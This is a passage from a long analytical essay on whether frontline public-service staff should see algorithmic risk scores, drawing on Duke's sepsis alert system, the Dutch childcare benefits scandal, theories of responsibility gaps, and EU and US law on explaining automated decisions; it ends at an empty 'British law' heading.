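The interviews took place in the system's first six months, and Duke has changed the system since. It stopped requiring a call when the physician had already ruled out sepsis or begun treatment, which eliminated many calls that gave physicians no new information. It also gave nurses more space for comments. The system went into the emergency departments of all three Duke hospitals after the pilot ended in June 2019, according to Duke Health's undated page *Duke's Augmented Intelligence System Helps Prevent Sepsis in the ED*. The response team still consults the physician, who makes the decision.

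Later research has mostly examined the model's accuracy. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it in the emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review, calls its performance across health systems strong, which is still uncommon for sepsis models. It is less clear whether the model helps patients. Boussina and colleagues wrote in January 2024 that nobody had yet reported patient outcomes for it. Duke's registered trial put all of its 32,003 patients in a single group, according to Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*.

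The early interviews remain the main evidence on whether nurses can now give physicians better answers, since none of the above addresses that question. The researchers interviewed only 15 volunteers, four of whom had helped to design the system, and several of the researchers had helped to build it. The researchers may well have heard too favourable an account, although the physicians' complaints about false alarms and interruptions suggest that people felt free to criticise.

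### When neither colleague sees the score

Suppose the outreach worker refers the mother to the housing charity, and neither the worker nor the charity knows the family's rank. They can argue on equal terms about the unpaid rent or the missing cot, but neither can challenge the family's selection.

The label can still pass from one agency to another. If the worker writes "priority family" on the referral form, the charity may think that somebody at the county has assessed the family as urgent, and move the family up its own queue. The next county worker then reads in the file that the charity treated the case as urgent. The two agencies now seem to agree, but both are relying on a single flag of a kind that is wrong three times in four.

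Colleagues who can see risk scores can compare them. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) cites research by Kawakami and colleagues which found that Allegheny's call screeners had made a collaborative "game" of learning about their tool. Staff who never see a score can't pool what they notice this way, so a fault in the model could last longer.

When colleagues at a homeless shelter in Canada review decisions to bar clients, they have only the records to argue from. The shelter, the Calgary Drop-In Centre, serves nearly 7,000 people a year, and its staff can bar someone who endangers others, in serious cases for months. A committee of security, health care, housing and general staff reviews the more serious bars every week. Masrani, Messier and colleagues observed five of these meetings while designing new software for the committee (*Understanding Data Usage when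 Making High-Stakes Frontline Decisions in Homelessness Services*, 2025). One member projects a client's records on the wall, and everyone reads and discusses them. The committee may keep, shorten or lift the bar, or ask the people involved for more information. It decides by consensus if it can and otherwise by vote.

The researchers expected staff to want counts and summaries because the written logs can run to several paragraphs, but staff mostly resisted these and asked for the logs. Their preference makes sense, because the committee can't tell from a count of three previous bars whether the client started the fights. It might be able to tell from a log, and a nurse and a security coordinator can disagree about how to read that log.

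Taking away a score doesn't make the remaining evidence complete or fair. The committee relies on what a colleague wrote down after a confrontation, and the client isn't in the room to dispute it. It also has little time to argue from the records, because it reviews 20 to 40 people in a meeting of two hours or more. A two-hour meeting allows three to six minutes for each person.

Showing everyone a score does not provide the missing reasons either. Masrani and colleagues cite research by Karusala and colleagues on tools such as the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire once widely used to rank homeless people by vulnerability. Workers sometimes liked that the score seemed objective, but they still valued case notes for understanding what a client needed. They also felt unable to use the tools with integrity.

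For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months at a child welfare agency in the American Midwest, attending 55 meetings and interviewing 20 people. They found that a tool gets collective support within an agency only if both caseworkers and managers trust the outcome it targets. A supervisor who trusts a score can't pass that trust on to a caseworker who has never seen the score or learned what it predicts.

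### Whether hiding the score improves the discussion

People who favour hiding scores can argue that it improves discussion, because colleagues who can't cite a number have to rely on the facts of the case. Duke's experience offers some support for this, since the physicians couldn't see the app and the nurses came to each call with facts from the chart.

But the nurses prepared those facts because the physicians could refuse their requests. If the nurses had been able to order treatment, a physician who couldn't see the score might have received an instruction without any facts. The Colorado trial also counts against the claim, because it suggests that staff can have a good discussion with the score in front of them. Teams that could see a score seem to have paid more attention to what was new in an allegation.

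The opposing claim is that a hidden score gives undisclosed authority to whoever holds it. This objection is serious when the holder is senior and doesn't mention the score. A supervisor who says "I'm not comfortable closing this one" may influence her colleagues more than the score would have, because they hear an experienced person's doubt but not how often the prediction behind it is wrong. They may also assume she noticed something in the case. The objection is much weaker against Duke's arrangement, where the nurse disclosed the flag at once and the physician made the final decision.

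A caseworker who doesn't know that the agency scores families can't ask whether a score is the reason for an instruction. Even if she does know, a supervisor who may not discuss the score can't answer her openly. A defender of secrecy could reply that supervisors always know things their staff don't, such as next month's budget or a confidential complaint, and often give instructions without explaining them. But staff know that budgets and complaints exist, so they can ask whether one of them is the reason.

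Once a colleague has recorded her own view, hiding the score from her only stops her from correcting a supervisor who has relied on it too heavily. An agency can keep the model's exact weights confidential and still require anyone who uses a score to influence a colleague's decision to say so. It can also require that person to write in the file what the score predicted and what the colleague replied.

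## Who answers for a decision shaped by a hidden score

Suppose the mother in the invented county complains about the outreach worker's visit. The worker says the mother's name was on her list. The programme officer who exported the list says the software flags every family ranked 19 or 20. The managers say they chose the threshold but never looked at individual families, and the analysts say they built the model but don't decide whom to visit. All of them may be telling the truth, but the mother still doesn't know why the county chose her.

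It is tempting to conclude that nobody is accountable for the visit. The argument for that conclusion runs as follows:

1. A person can answer for a decision only if she can give the reasons that produced it.
2. The hidden score helped to produce the selection decision.
3. The worker cannot know or examine the score.
4. The worker therefore cannot answer for the selection decision.
5. If nobody else is obliged and able to answer for it, there is an accountability gap.

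### Answering, blame and liability

The argument is about answerability, which people easily confuse with blame and liability. Blaming someone means judging that she did wrong and has no good excuse, such as not knowing something she could not have found out. Liability is a legal obligation to pay compensation or accept a penalty, and the law can impose it on someone who did nothing wrong. Employers, for example, often have to pay for their employees' mistakes.

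The outreach worker has to answer when her supervisor asks why a family needs weekly visits, although nobody suspects her of doing anything wrong. If the county mixes up two women's records, it may have to compensate one of them even if no employee was careless. A manager who keeps using a list she knows is full of errors deserves blame, whether or not a court would make anyone pay.

Hiding a score from a worker should protect her from blame if the score turns out to have shaped her decision, because she has a good excuse. But it doesn't help her explain the decision to the mother it affected. Compensation doesn't settle what the agency owes the mother either, because the agency can pay her without telling her why it picked her.

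### Whether only the real reasons will do

It is reasonable to require that a worker either give true and sufficient reasons for a decision herself or name someone who will. Requiring her to give the reasons that produced the decision would be too strict, because she can't list everything that made her uneasy in a kitchen, though she can still answer for what she did about it. A nurse who gives a patient a drug because a doctor prescribed it can answer by referring the patient to the doctor, as long as the patient can then ask the doctor.

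A defender of hidden scores could go further and say that the real reasons don't matter when there is independent evidence. A benefits official who finds that a claimant has left out some income can justify correcting the payment, whatever brought the claim to his desk. An investigator who finds an injured child doesn't need a score to justify acting. This argument is right about the case decision, and an official who has never seen the score is especially well placed to say that his evidence doesn't depend on it.

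Independent evidence for each correction does not justify how the agency chose which claims to check. Suppose a benefits agency has 1,000 claimants who are citizens and 1,000 who are not, and 10% of each group have made a mistake. The agency checks 100 citizens and 300 non-citizens, chosen at random within each group, and corrects 10 citizens' claims and 30 non-citizens' claims. Independent evidence justifies all 40 corrections. But the agency was three times as likely to catch a non-citizen's mistake as a citizen's, and it checked 270 non-citizens who had made no mistake, compared with 90 citizens. An official who saw only his own files could defend everything he did and never notice the pattern.

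Evidence found after a selection can't justify it either. If police officers search a man's car because they dislike the look of him, finding drugs doesn't justify the search. The county likewise has to justify its visit to the mother with what it knew beforehand.

### What the worker cannot know

A score doesn't always change which cases an agency selects. An Allegheny call screener who hears a credible report of a toddler with a broken arm will probably send an investigator whatever the score is. The score made a difference if the agency would not have selected the case without it. In the invented county it clearly did, because the worker's list has no other source.

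Saying that the worker "cannot" know the score could mean that nobody understands how the model reached its result, or that somebody does and hasn't told her. The mother's score is a sum of weights in a database, and an analyst could read off the largest ones in a few minutes. The worker therefore doesn't know because of how the county arranged things, and the county can't use her ignorance as an excuse.

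A worker may be partly responsible for her own ignorance. If she notices that many families on her list have stayed in a shelter and never asks why, she has to answer for not asking. New York's caseworkers don't know about the flags, so they have no opportunity to ask about them.

The worker can answer for the case decision and for what she did with any doubts about her list, but she can't answer for the selection decision on her own.

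### Whether the agency can answer instead

One could reply that the county should explain the selection, not the outreach worker, because the county chose the family. Bovens's definition of accountability allows the actor to be an organisation, and officials routinely explain decisions they didn't make. On this view, the county can hide every score from its outreach workers without creating an accountability gap, as long as it gives someone the job of explaining selections.

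This reply is largely right, so the argument for a gap does not prove that workers must see scores. But an agency can answer only through a person, who needs access to the score and the records behind it, a duty to reply to the particular client, and enough authority to correct a mistake. In the invented county, the analysts have the access and the complaints office has the duty, so the mother can go back and forth between them without getting an answer. Los Angeles County's callers and researchers are in much the same position.

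The answer also has to come while the client can still use it, and she has to know there is a score to ask about. A court may be able to order an agency to give its reasons, but that won't help a parent who has never heard of the model.

Someone at headquarters will also lack information the worker can get. An analyst can see that an old hotline call raised the mother's rank, but not that the call was about another woman. The mother knows that, and she is most likely to tell the outreach worker. Whoever answers for selections therefore has to be someone the worker can reach and who will act on what the worker reports.

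### Many hands, learning machines and crumple zones

Philosophers and social scientists have described several ways responsibility can be lost in large organisations and automated systems. Most were writing about cases other than deliberately hidden scores.

The American political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). The problem is that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson thought the two usual solutions distorted the idea of responsibility. The hierarchical solution puts the responsibility on whoever is at the top, and the collective solution spreads it over the whole group. He preferred to judge each official by whether their acts or omissions helped to cause the result and whether they acted freely and knowingly.

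The mother's complaint is a problem of many hands, since at least four sets of people helped to bring about the visit. Applying Thompson's test to each of them gives a clearer result than their replies suggest. The outreach worker helped to cause the visit but didn't know the reason for it. If a manager decided to withhold the score from the worker, that manager knowingly caused the worker's ignorance and could have done otherwise. Withholding a score can therefore make it easier to find somebody responsible. But there may have been no such decision. Perhaps a programmer left the score off the list because nobody had asked for it, in which case the question is who should have noticed the omission.

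In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine keeps learning while in use, its maker and operator can't, even in principle, predict what it will do, and so can't fairly be held responsible for its actions. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

Matthias's argument doesn't apply to a score that the agency can explain but chooses not to. The county could explain its score to someone, an option missing from his dilemma. His argument would apply if the county replaced its formula with a model that even its analysts couldn't interpret. Showing the worker the score would not then tell her the reasons behind it, and no one else could tell her either. The county might still justify using the model by its record of correct flags, but it couldn't tell the mother why she was on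 the list.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), who also studied the nurses at Duke, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" protects the technology instead, because after an accident the nearest human takes the blame for something they had little control over.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in an important tank, so the operators had to judge it from another tank, which stayed full while the reactor was losing water. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a headline. A presidential commission recognised the deeper problems at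 the plant but still wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

A frontline worker who misses a danger that was visible on someone else's screen is in a similar position to those operators. Elish's account applies whether the information is missing because of a policy, a badly designed display or a model that nobody understands. But the account describes a common pattern, and whether a given case fits it depends on whom people blamed.

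In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that the "responsibility gap" is at least four connected problems. The table applies them to the invented county.

| Gap | What is missing | When the county withholds a score |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly take the blame, because everyone involved has a good excuse | Often no gap, because somebody chose to withhold the score or should have noticed that it was missing |
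| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | The worker can't tell the mother or a colleague why she came to this house |
| Public accountability | Citizens' ability to get an explanation from a public agency | A gap unless someone at the county has the duty and the means to reply |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | The worker can't recognise a faulty score, and the analysts never meet the families |

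This account suits hidden scores better than Matthias's because it doesn't depend on machines that learn. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies can create such gaps with quite simple technology, and that the obstacle may be organisational or legal secrecy. They also warn against "solutionism", the belief that a new technical or legal tool will be enough. A list of reasons on the worker's screen, for instance, would achieve little if she had no time to read it and nobody to report its errors to.

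### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A model that did not show staff the reasons for its scores contributed to a scandal that brought down the Dutch government. The state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance, up to 96% for those on low incomes, and reclaims any excess later. From 2013 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, used a "risk classification model" to find applications that were likely to contain errors.

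The fullest official account of the model is Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020). The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre, to give each application a risk score from 0 to 1. Every month the 100 applications with the highest scores went to staff for a manual check. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Lacking Dutch citizenship raised the score, but could not produce a high score by itself.

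The officials carrying out these checks could not see which indicators produced a score. The tax authority told the regulator in writing that the employee handling a case did not know why the system had selected it. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the model a "black box" for this reason, and argues that using it made meaningful accountability impossible.

Yet the reasons for the scores existed in readable form. The tax authority gave Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens eight "scorecards" from 2016 to 2019, which listed the indicators and the points for each. In May 2018, for example, the citizenship indicator was worth either 8 points or minus 1. Someone could have shown these tables to the reviewing officials, so this was not the responsibility gap that Matthias described, even though the model was self-learning, the kind that worried him.

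It is less certain that showing officials what affected the score would have helped. Some might have objected to the use of citizenship, but those who themselves singled people out by nationality might have seen nothing wrong with it. Amnesty International also reports that officials searched their databases for people of particular nationalities, and that some called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, the authority investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

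Being selected could delay a family's payments and lead to a demand for more evidence. Parents who asked what was wrong or missing often got no reply. An official could label a parent a fraudster for any error, however small, and a missing signature could be enough for the authority to reclaim everything it had paid. If a parent labelled this way had received more than €10,000 a year, or owed more than €3,000, the authority automatically added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence". That finding ruled out repayment in instalments, and some families lost their homes.

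The model caused only part of this harm, as Amnesty International says. If staff checked 100 applications a month, they would have checked 8,400 in seven years, but the government has recognised more than 43,000 parents as victims. Harsh repayment rules ruined parents over small errors, however the tax authority found them. The authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to keep finding fraud.

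### Who answered for it

In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of its benefits division admitted that the authority's earlier statements had been incorrect or incomplete. The regulator could demand documents and still waited 21 months for that admission, so an individual parent had little chance of finding this out.

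A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the victims had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the whole cabinet resigned the next month. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found the use of nationality in the model unlawful and discriminatory, and held the finance minister responsible because he was legally in charge of the data. The minister was later fined €2.75 million as head of the tax authority, according to the Dutch technology news site Computable. Prosecutors decided against a criminal investigation of the tax authority, according to a January 2021 newspaper article cited by Amnesty International.

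These are mostly examples of the hierarchical responsibility that Thompson distrusted. Ministers lost their posts and a public body paid a fine, but parents can't learn from either consequence who made citizenship an indicator or why the reviewing official couldn't see it. Elish's account fits less well, because public blame went up to ministers and the system's failures harmed parents, who had never operated it.

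The government has also accepted a great deal of financial responsibility. Every recognised victim receives at least €30,000, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), a government announcement. About 9,000 parents were waiting for a commission to assess their actual losses, which would have taken another 15 years. The government asked them to choose a quicker route that pays standard amounts, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026).

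Compensation on this scale has not depended on establishing exactly what happened to each family. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that an investigation by the newspaper NRC found the ministry had paid at least 20,000 parents who were not victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) explains that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this, which delayed help for the real victims.

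Although the Dutch state has accepted blame and paid heavily, parents who want to know why the authority accused them may still not get an answer. Joop's *Belastingdienst houdt nog altijd cruciale informatie achter voor slachtoffers toeslagenschandaal* summarises reporting by the newspaper Trouw on an internal memo from September 2025. The memo showed that officials were systematically withholding the documents behind findings of intent or gross negligence, and acknowledged that this would not survive an appeal. The finance ministry replied that it had always aimed to meet its legal obligations.

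### A harmless family under investigation

Suppose the invented county used its list for compulsory investigations instead of voluntary visits. An investigator questions the mother, looks in her cupboards, speaks to her doctor and finds nothing wrong. The mother has had a frightening month because of a mistaken flag.

There may be nobody to blame, because most of this model's flags are wrong even when everyone does their job properly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a similar point made by the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who note that bridges sometimes collapse even when their builders took every reasonable precaution. Society accepts some accidents that are no one's fault, provided the risks are low enough and fairly shared.

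That may excuse the county from blame, but it still owes the mother an answer. It has to defend a policy of investigating three families unnecessarily for each one heading for a foster care placement, which is harder to defend when the family can't refuse. The county also has to show that it shared the burden of these investigations fairly, and nothing the investigator found in the house can show that.

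The investigator has to answer for how she treated the family and how quickly she closed the case. She can't answer for the flag, and shouldn't have to. If the county has a named person who can look up the mother's records, explain the flag and correct any errors, there is no gap in accountability, even if the explanation upsets the mother. That person deserves blame if they learn that the hotline call was about somebody else and leave it in the file.

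### A closed case and an injured child

An investigator visits a family, finds no cause for concern and closes the case. Her supervisor can see that the family has the highest possible risk score but approves the closure without mentioning it. Two months later a parent seriously injures the child.

The investigator's name is on the closing report, so she is the obvious person to blame, which would put her in Elish's crumple zone. Whether she deserves the blame depends on what she knew and what she should have found out. If she ignored a bruise, she is at fault whatever the score was. If she did a careful visit and the signs weren't there, she has a good excuse because she couldn't see the score, though newspapers may ignore it.

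The supervisor had the information and the authority to ask for a second visit, so she has more to answer for, but she may not be to blame either. If the score predicts serious injury as well as the invented county's score predicts foster care, four out of five closures like this one would have ended without an injury. She might reasonably have decided that the investigator's findings outweighed the score. But she has to be able to show that she considered the score, and if she wrote nothing down, nobody can tell whether she weighed it or overlooked it.

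If the agency's rules forbade the supervisor to mention the score, some of the responsibility moves to whoever wrote the rules. They knew that investigators would close cases without information that might have changed their minds. They might reply that secrecy kept investigators' judgement independent and protected more children in the long run. But that gives the supervisor no reason to stay silent after the investigator has submitted the report.

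Some investigators might prefer not to see the score. If it is in the file, a lawyer can say that the investigator "saw a 20 and closed the case anyway", and the investigator may keep harmless families under investigation to protect herself. Hiding the score from investigators doesn't remove this problem, because the supervisor then has the same incentive and has never met the family. The agency may have to compensate the child even if neither the investigator nor the supervisor was at fault.

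### A case that could be flagged or random

Suppose the invented county, like DWP, mixes in randomly chosen cases without telling the worker which ones are random, and that they make up half of her cases. When a client asks "why me?", she has an even chance of being right if she guesses between the risk score and random selection.

A complete answer for a client whose case was chosen at random is that the county checks some families by lot and her name came up, which reveals nothing about her. If the case was flagged, the answer has to mention her records. The worker can't truthfully give either answer because she doesn't know how the case was chosen. If the county lets her, she can tell the client this and explain that it chooses some cases with a model and others at random. DWP's employees can't give that explanation because they don't know about the model.

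Hiding the risk score from a worker makes it easier for her to answer for her decision. She has no reason to assume that a case is suspicious, so she can credibly say that she relied on the evidence. However, she is less able to answer for why the case reached her. An agency could reasonably accept that trade-off if it recorded how it chose each case and made someone responsible for checking the record when a client asked.

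In a blinded medical trial, the doctor similarly doesn't know whether a patient is receiving the drug or a placebo, but someone holds the code and can reveal the treatment if the patient needs to know. An agency lacks this safeguard if it hides how it chose a case and has nobody who will look it up for the client.

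## Legal duties to give reasons

Whether the mother in the invented county gets an answer depends partly on whether the law obliges anyone to give her one. In the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, the duty to explain usually falls on the agency. An outreach worker who can't explain a score she has never seen is therefore not breaking the law, though her employer may be. Most of these duties also apply only to decisions that change someone's legal position or affect them about as seriously, and it is often doubtful whether selecting a case for attention counts as such a decision.

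### When a score is itself a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under Article 22, an organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The person can then ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automation. An agency whose employees make the final decision can therefore argue that it has no duty to explain the logic.

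The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected one version of that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

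The CJEU held that producing the score was a decision under Article 22, because lenders drew strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to give her one. The invented county's outreach worker is in much the same position as the bank.

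The ruling was about a company that sells scores to other companies, but commentators have read it more widely. The title of Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* states the general lesson. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* infers that human involvement at the bank made no difference, because staff nearly always followed the score. The gap in accountability that arises between two organisations can also arise inside a public agency that scores its own clients. The agency could reply that the court was closing a gap between organisations and that a single agency has all the information, but if the caseworker's decision counts as human and the scoring as mere preparation, nobody owes the client an explanation of the score's logic.

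Hiding the score makes the case decision look more human, since an official who never sees a score can't draw strongly on it. But it doesn't add human judgment to the selection. In the invented county, nobody considers whether a particular family belongs on the list. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

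The county's best defence would be that its selection doesn't affect families seriously enough. That is plausible for an offer of voluntary visits, but less so for a compulsory investigation or a review that delays someone's benefits. A family could cite the Dutch data protection authority's advice that selecting a tax return for checking is itself a decision, but a court could disagree.

Even if Article 22 applies, a legislature can authorise the practice. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as purposes for which it might do so. The same passage says that a solely automated measure "should not concern a child". A family could cite this against an automated child protection list, although a preamble is not binding in itself.

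### What an explanation has to contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what a person in OQ's position can demand. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as poor. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court, the information she received even suggested that she was creditworthy.

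The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the company to hand over its mathematical formula. The CJEU decided that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because they are not concise and intelligible. CK had to be able to understand which of her data the company had used. The CJEU suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

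An explanation of that kind would help the mother in the invented county. Suppose the county told her that her rank would have been 17 without the old hotline call. She could then notice that the call was about another woman. The outreach worker can't work this out, and even a reasonable guess is not an account of the principles actually applied. But the duty falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides how and why it uses the data, so an analyst could write the explanation and the worker could hand it over in an envelope without seeing the score.

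A company that claims trade secrecy has to give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU stressed that the outcome should not be a refusal to provide any information at all. It also ruled out national laws that automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved.

The court added that CK could use the general right of access to obtain the credit profile itself. That right applies even when a decision is not solely automated. A client in an EU country may therefore be able to obtain a risk score that her caseworker can't see, unless a national law restricts access, for instance to protect an investigation. The EU is still negotiating changes to the GDPR, and the consultancy usd expects an agreement in the first half of 2027.

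### Overseeing a score without seeing it

The EU's AI Act adds rules for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires companies that provide such a system to enable its overseers to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Organisations that use the system ("deployers" in the Act) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

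A caseworker who can't see the score can't do this job. She has no output to interpret, and closing the case doesn't reverse the output, because the model selected the family for a visit that she has already made. The Act and the agencies also take opposite approaches to automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the Act's requirement that providers enable awareness of the bias, which presupposes an overseer who sees the output and avoids relying on it too much. Allegheny County and DWP try to prevent the bias by hiding the output from staff.

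An agency can avoid the conflict because the Act doesn't make every employee who handles a case an overseer. It could keep the scores from its investigators and have someone else check the list before anyone acts on it. That person would need the scores, the underlying records and the power to remove a name. Alternatively, the investigator could record her own view before seeing the score. But the agency can't present an investigator who never sees the score as its human oversight of the model. The invented county has no overseer.

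Deployers will also have to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, with exceptions for some police work. It would be odd for an agency to tell clients about a model but keep it secret from their caseworkers.

At present, though, the Act gives staff very little. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended it in July, requires organisations to "take measures to support" AI literacy among staff who deal with the operation and use of AI systems, but explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level. An agency might even argue that a caseworker who doesn't know about a model isn't dealing with its use.

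Clients have a separate right under Article 86, whose amended text is on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. They can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a listed high-risk system and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, asked in a commentary what this adds if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation. The main addition is that Article 86 also covers decisions that aren't solely automated, so an agency can't avoid it just by having an employee sign the decision letter.

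It is less clear how much an agency would have to say. It might tell a claimant, "A model selected your claim for review, and an official stopped your payments because you had not declared a second job." That describes the model's role and the main elements of the decision, but not why the model selected her claim. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues, using credit scoring as its example, that technical methods for generating explanations are inadequate and that "explanation" in Article 86 should be read broadly. It argues for what it calls "justifiable AI". This is a proposed interpretation, and a court may prefer a narrower one.

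The 2026 amendment postponed the rules on oversight and deployers but left the date for Article 86 alone.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Measures to support staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025, in weaker form since July 2026 |
| Right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 |
| Oversight and deployers' duties, for listed uses such as deciding on public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties, for AI in certain regulated products, including some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
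| Deadline for public authorities to bring older high-risk systems into line | 2 August 2030 |

The right to an explanation under Article 86 may apply to fewer systems for now than its start date suggests, because the amended Act exempts high-risk systems that go into service before 2 December 2027 from nearly all its rules, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts every risk model a public agency uses today, and the agency could wait until 2030 before it had to explain anything under Article 86.

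Some models may never be covered by the Act. Its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating people's eligibility for public benefits and services, but it doesn't mention child protection investigations. The Act also has an exception for systems that only prepare for a human assessment. A selection tool seems to fit that description, but the exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people, as risk scores do. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to help organisations decide which systems count as high-risk, but they are not final.

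### Due process in American courts

American clients mostly have to rely on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which applies when the government deprives someone of life, liberty or property. Property includes benefits to which a person is legally entitled. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must notify welfare recipients of the reasons and give them a hearing before cutting off their payments. The official who decides after the hearing must state the reasons and the evidence for the decision.

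In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, courts applied these principles to a formula Idaho used to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, based on an assessment of each person's needs. When some budgets fell sharply, the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that a notice must explain the reason for a cut in enough detail for the person to prepare a response. An assessor who had only recorded someone's needs couldn't have given that reason, because it depended on the formula. The following year, the trial court ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it violated due process. The state had discarded about two-thirds of its records because of errors and gaps before building it.

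Houston's school district used a private company's software to score teachers by their pupils' test results, and could dismiss those with low scores. Neither the teachers nor the district could check the calculations, because the company kept its method secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial, reasoning that they had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. He wrote that if a public agency bases such important decisions on secret algorithms, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret intact. He did not order the company to reveal its method. The two sides settled before trial, so the case is weaker authority than people sometimes suggest.

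In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges who consider risk scores at sentencing must explain which other factors support the sentence. The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis had read a report that included his scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Neither Loomis nor the judge knew how the tool weighted its inputs. The court found no violation of due process, partly because Loomis had seen the same scores as the judge and could check his own answers to the questionnaire. But it said that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that the report must warn judges about the tool's limitations.

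In all three cases the decision-makers saw the result but not the method behind it. A score that influences a decision seems harder to defend when neither the decision-maker nor the person affected can see it. Wisconsin's court had to distinguish *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court set aside a death sentence because the judge had relied on confidential information that the defendant never had a chance to answer. None of these cases decided whether that reasoning extends to a benefits office or a child protection agency, so applying it there is an inference from them.

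### Whether the score reaches a parent's lawyer

Once a case is in court, a parent's lawyer can use discovery to obtain relevant material from the other side. In a New York child protection case, the other side is the agency, which has the score even if its witness has never heard of it, so the caseworker's ignorance shouldn't prevent disclosure. The state's rules of civil procedure apply in these cases and require disclosure of everything "material and necessary" to either side's case.

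The agency's better objection is that the score is irrelevant. A judge has to decide whether a parent neglected a child, and how the case reached a specialist doesn't prove that either way. The parent's lawyer could answer that the flag led to extra interviews, so it helps explain why the agency has the evidence it does. That is a reasonable argument for disclosure, but a judge might not accept it. To request the score, the lawyer also has to know it exists, and New York family defenders say nothing they receive in discovery indicates that it does.

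Criminal law is stricter about official ignorance. Prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the defendant, and in *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) the Supreme Court held that this includes evidence known only to the police, so prosecutors have to find out what the police know. Under a similar rule, a child protection agency's lawyers would have to look up a parent's score and disclose it if it was unusually low. But child protection cases are civil, so parents can't count on that rule. The Markup reports that the New York Civil Liberties Union supports a state bill, the Digital Fairness Act, that would require agencies to tell people about an automated tool and let them contest its decision.

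### British law

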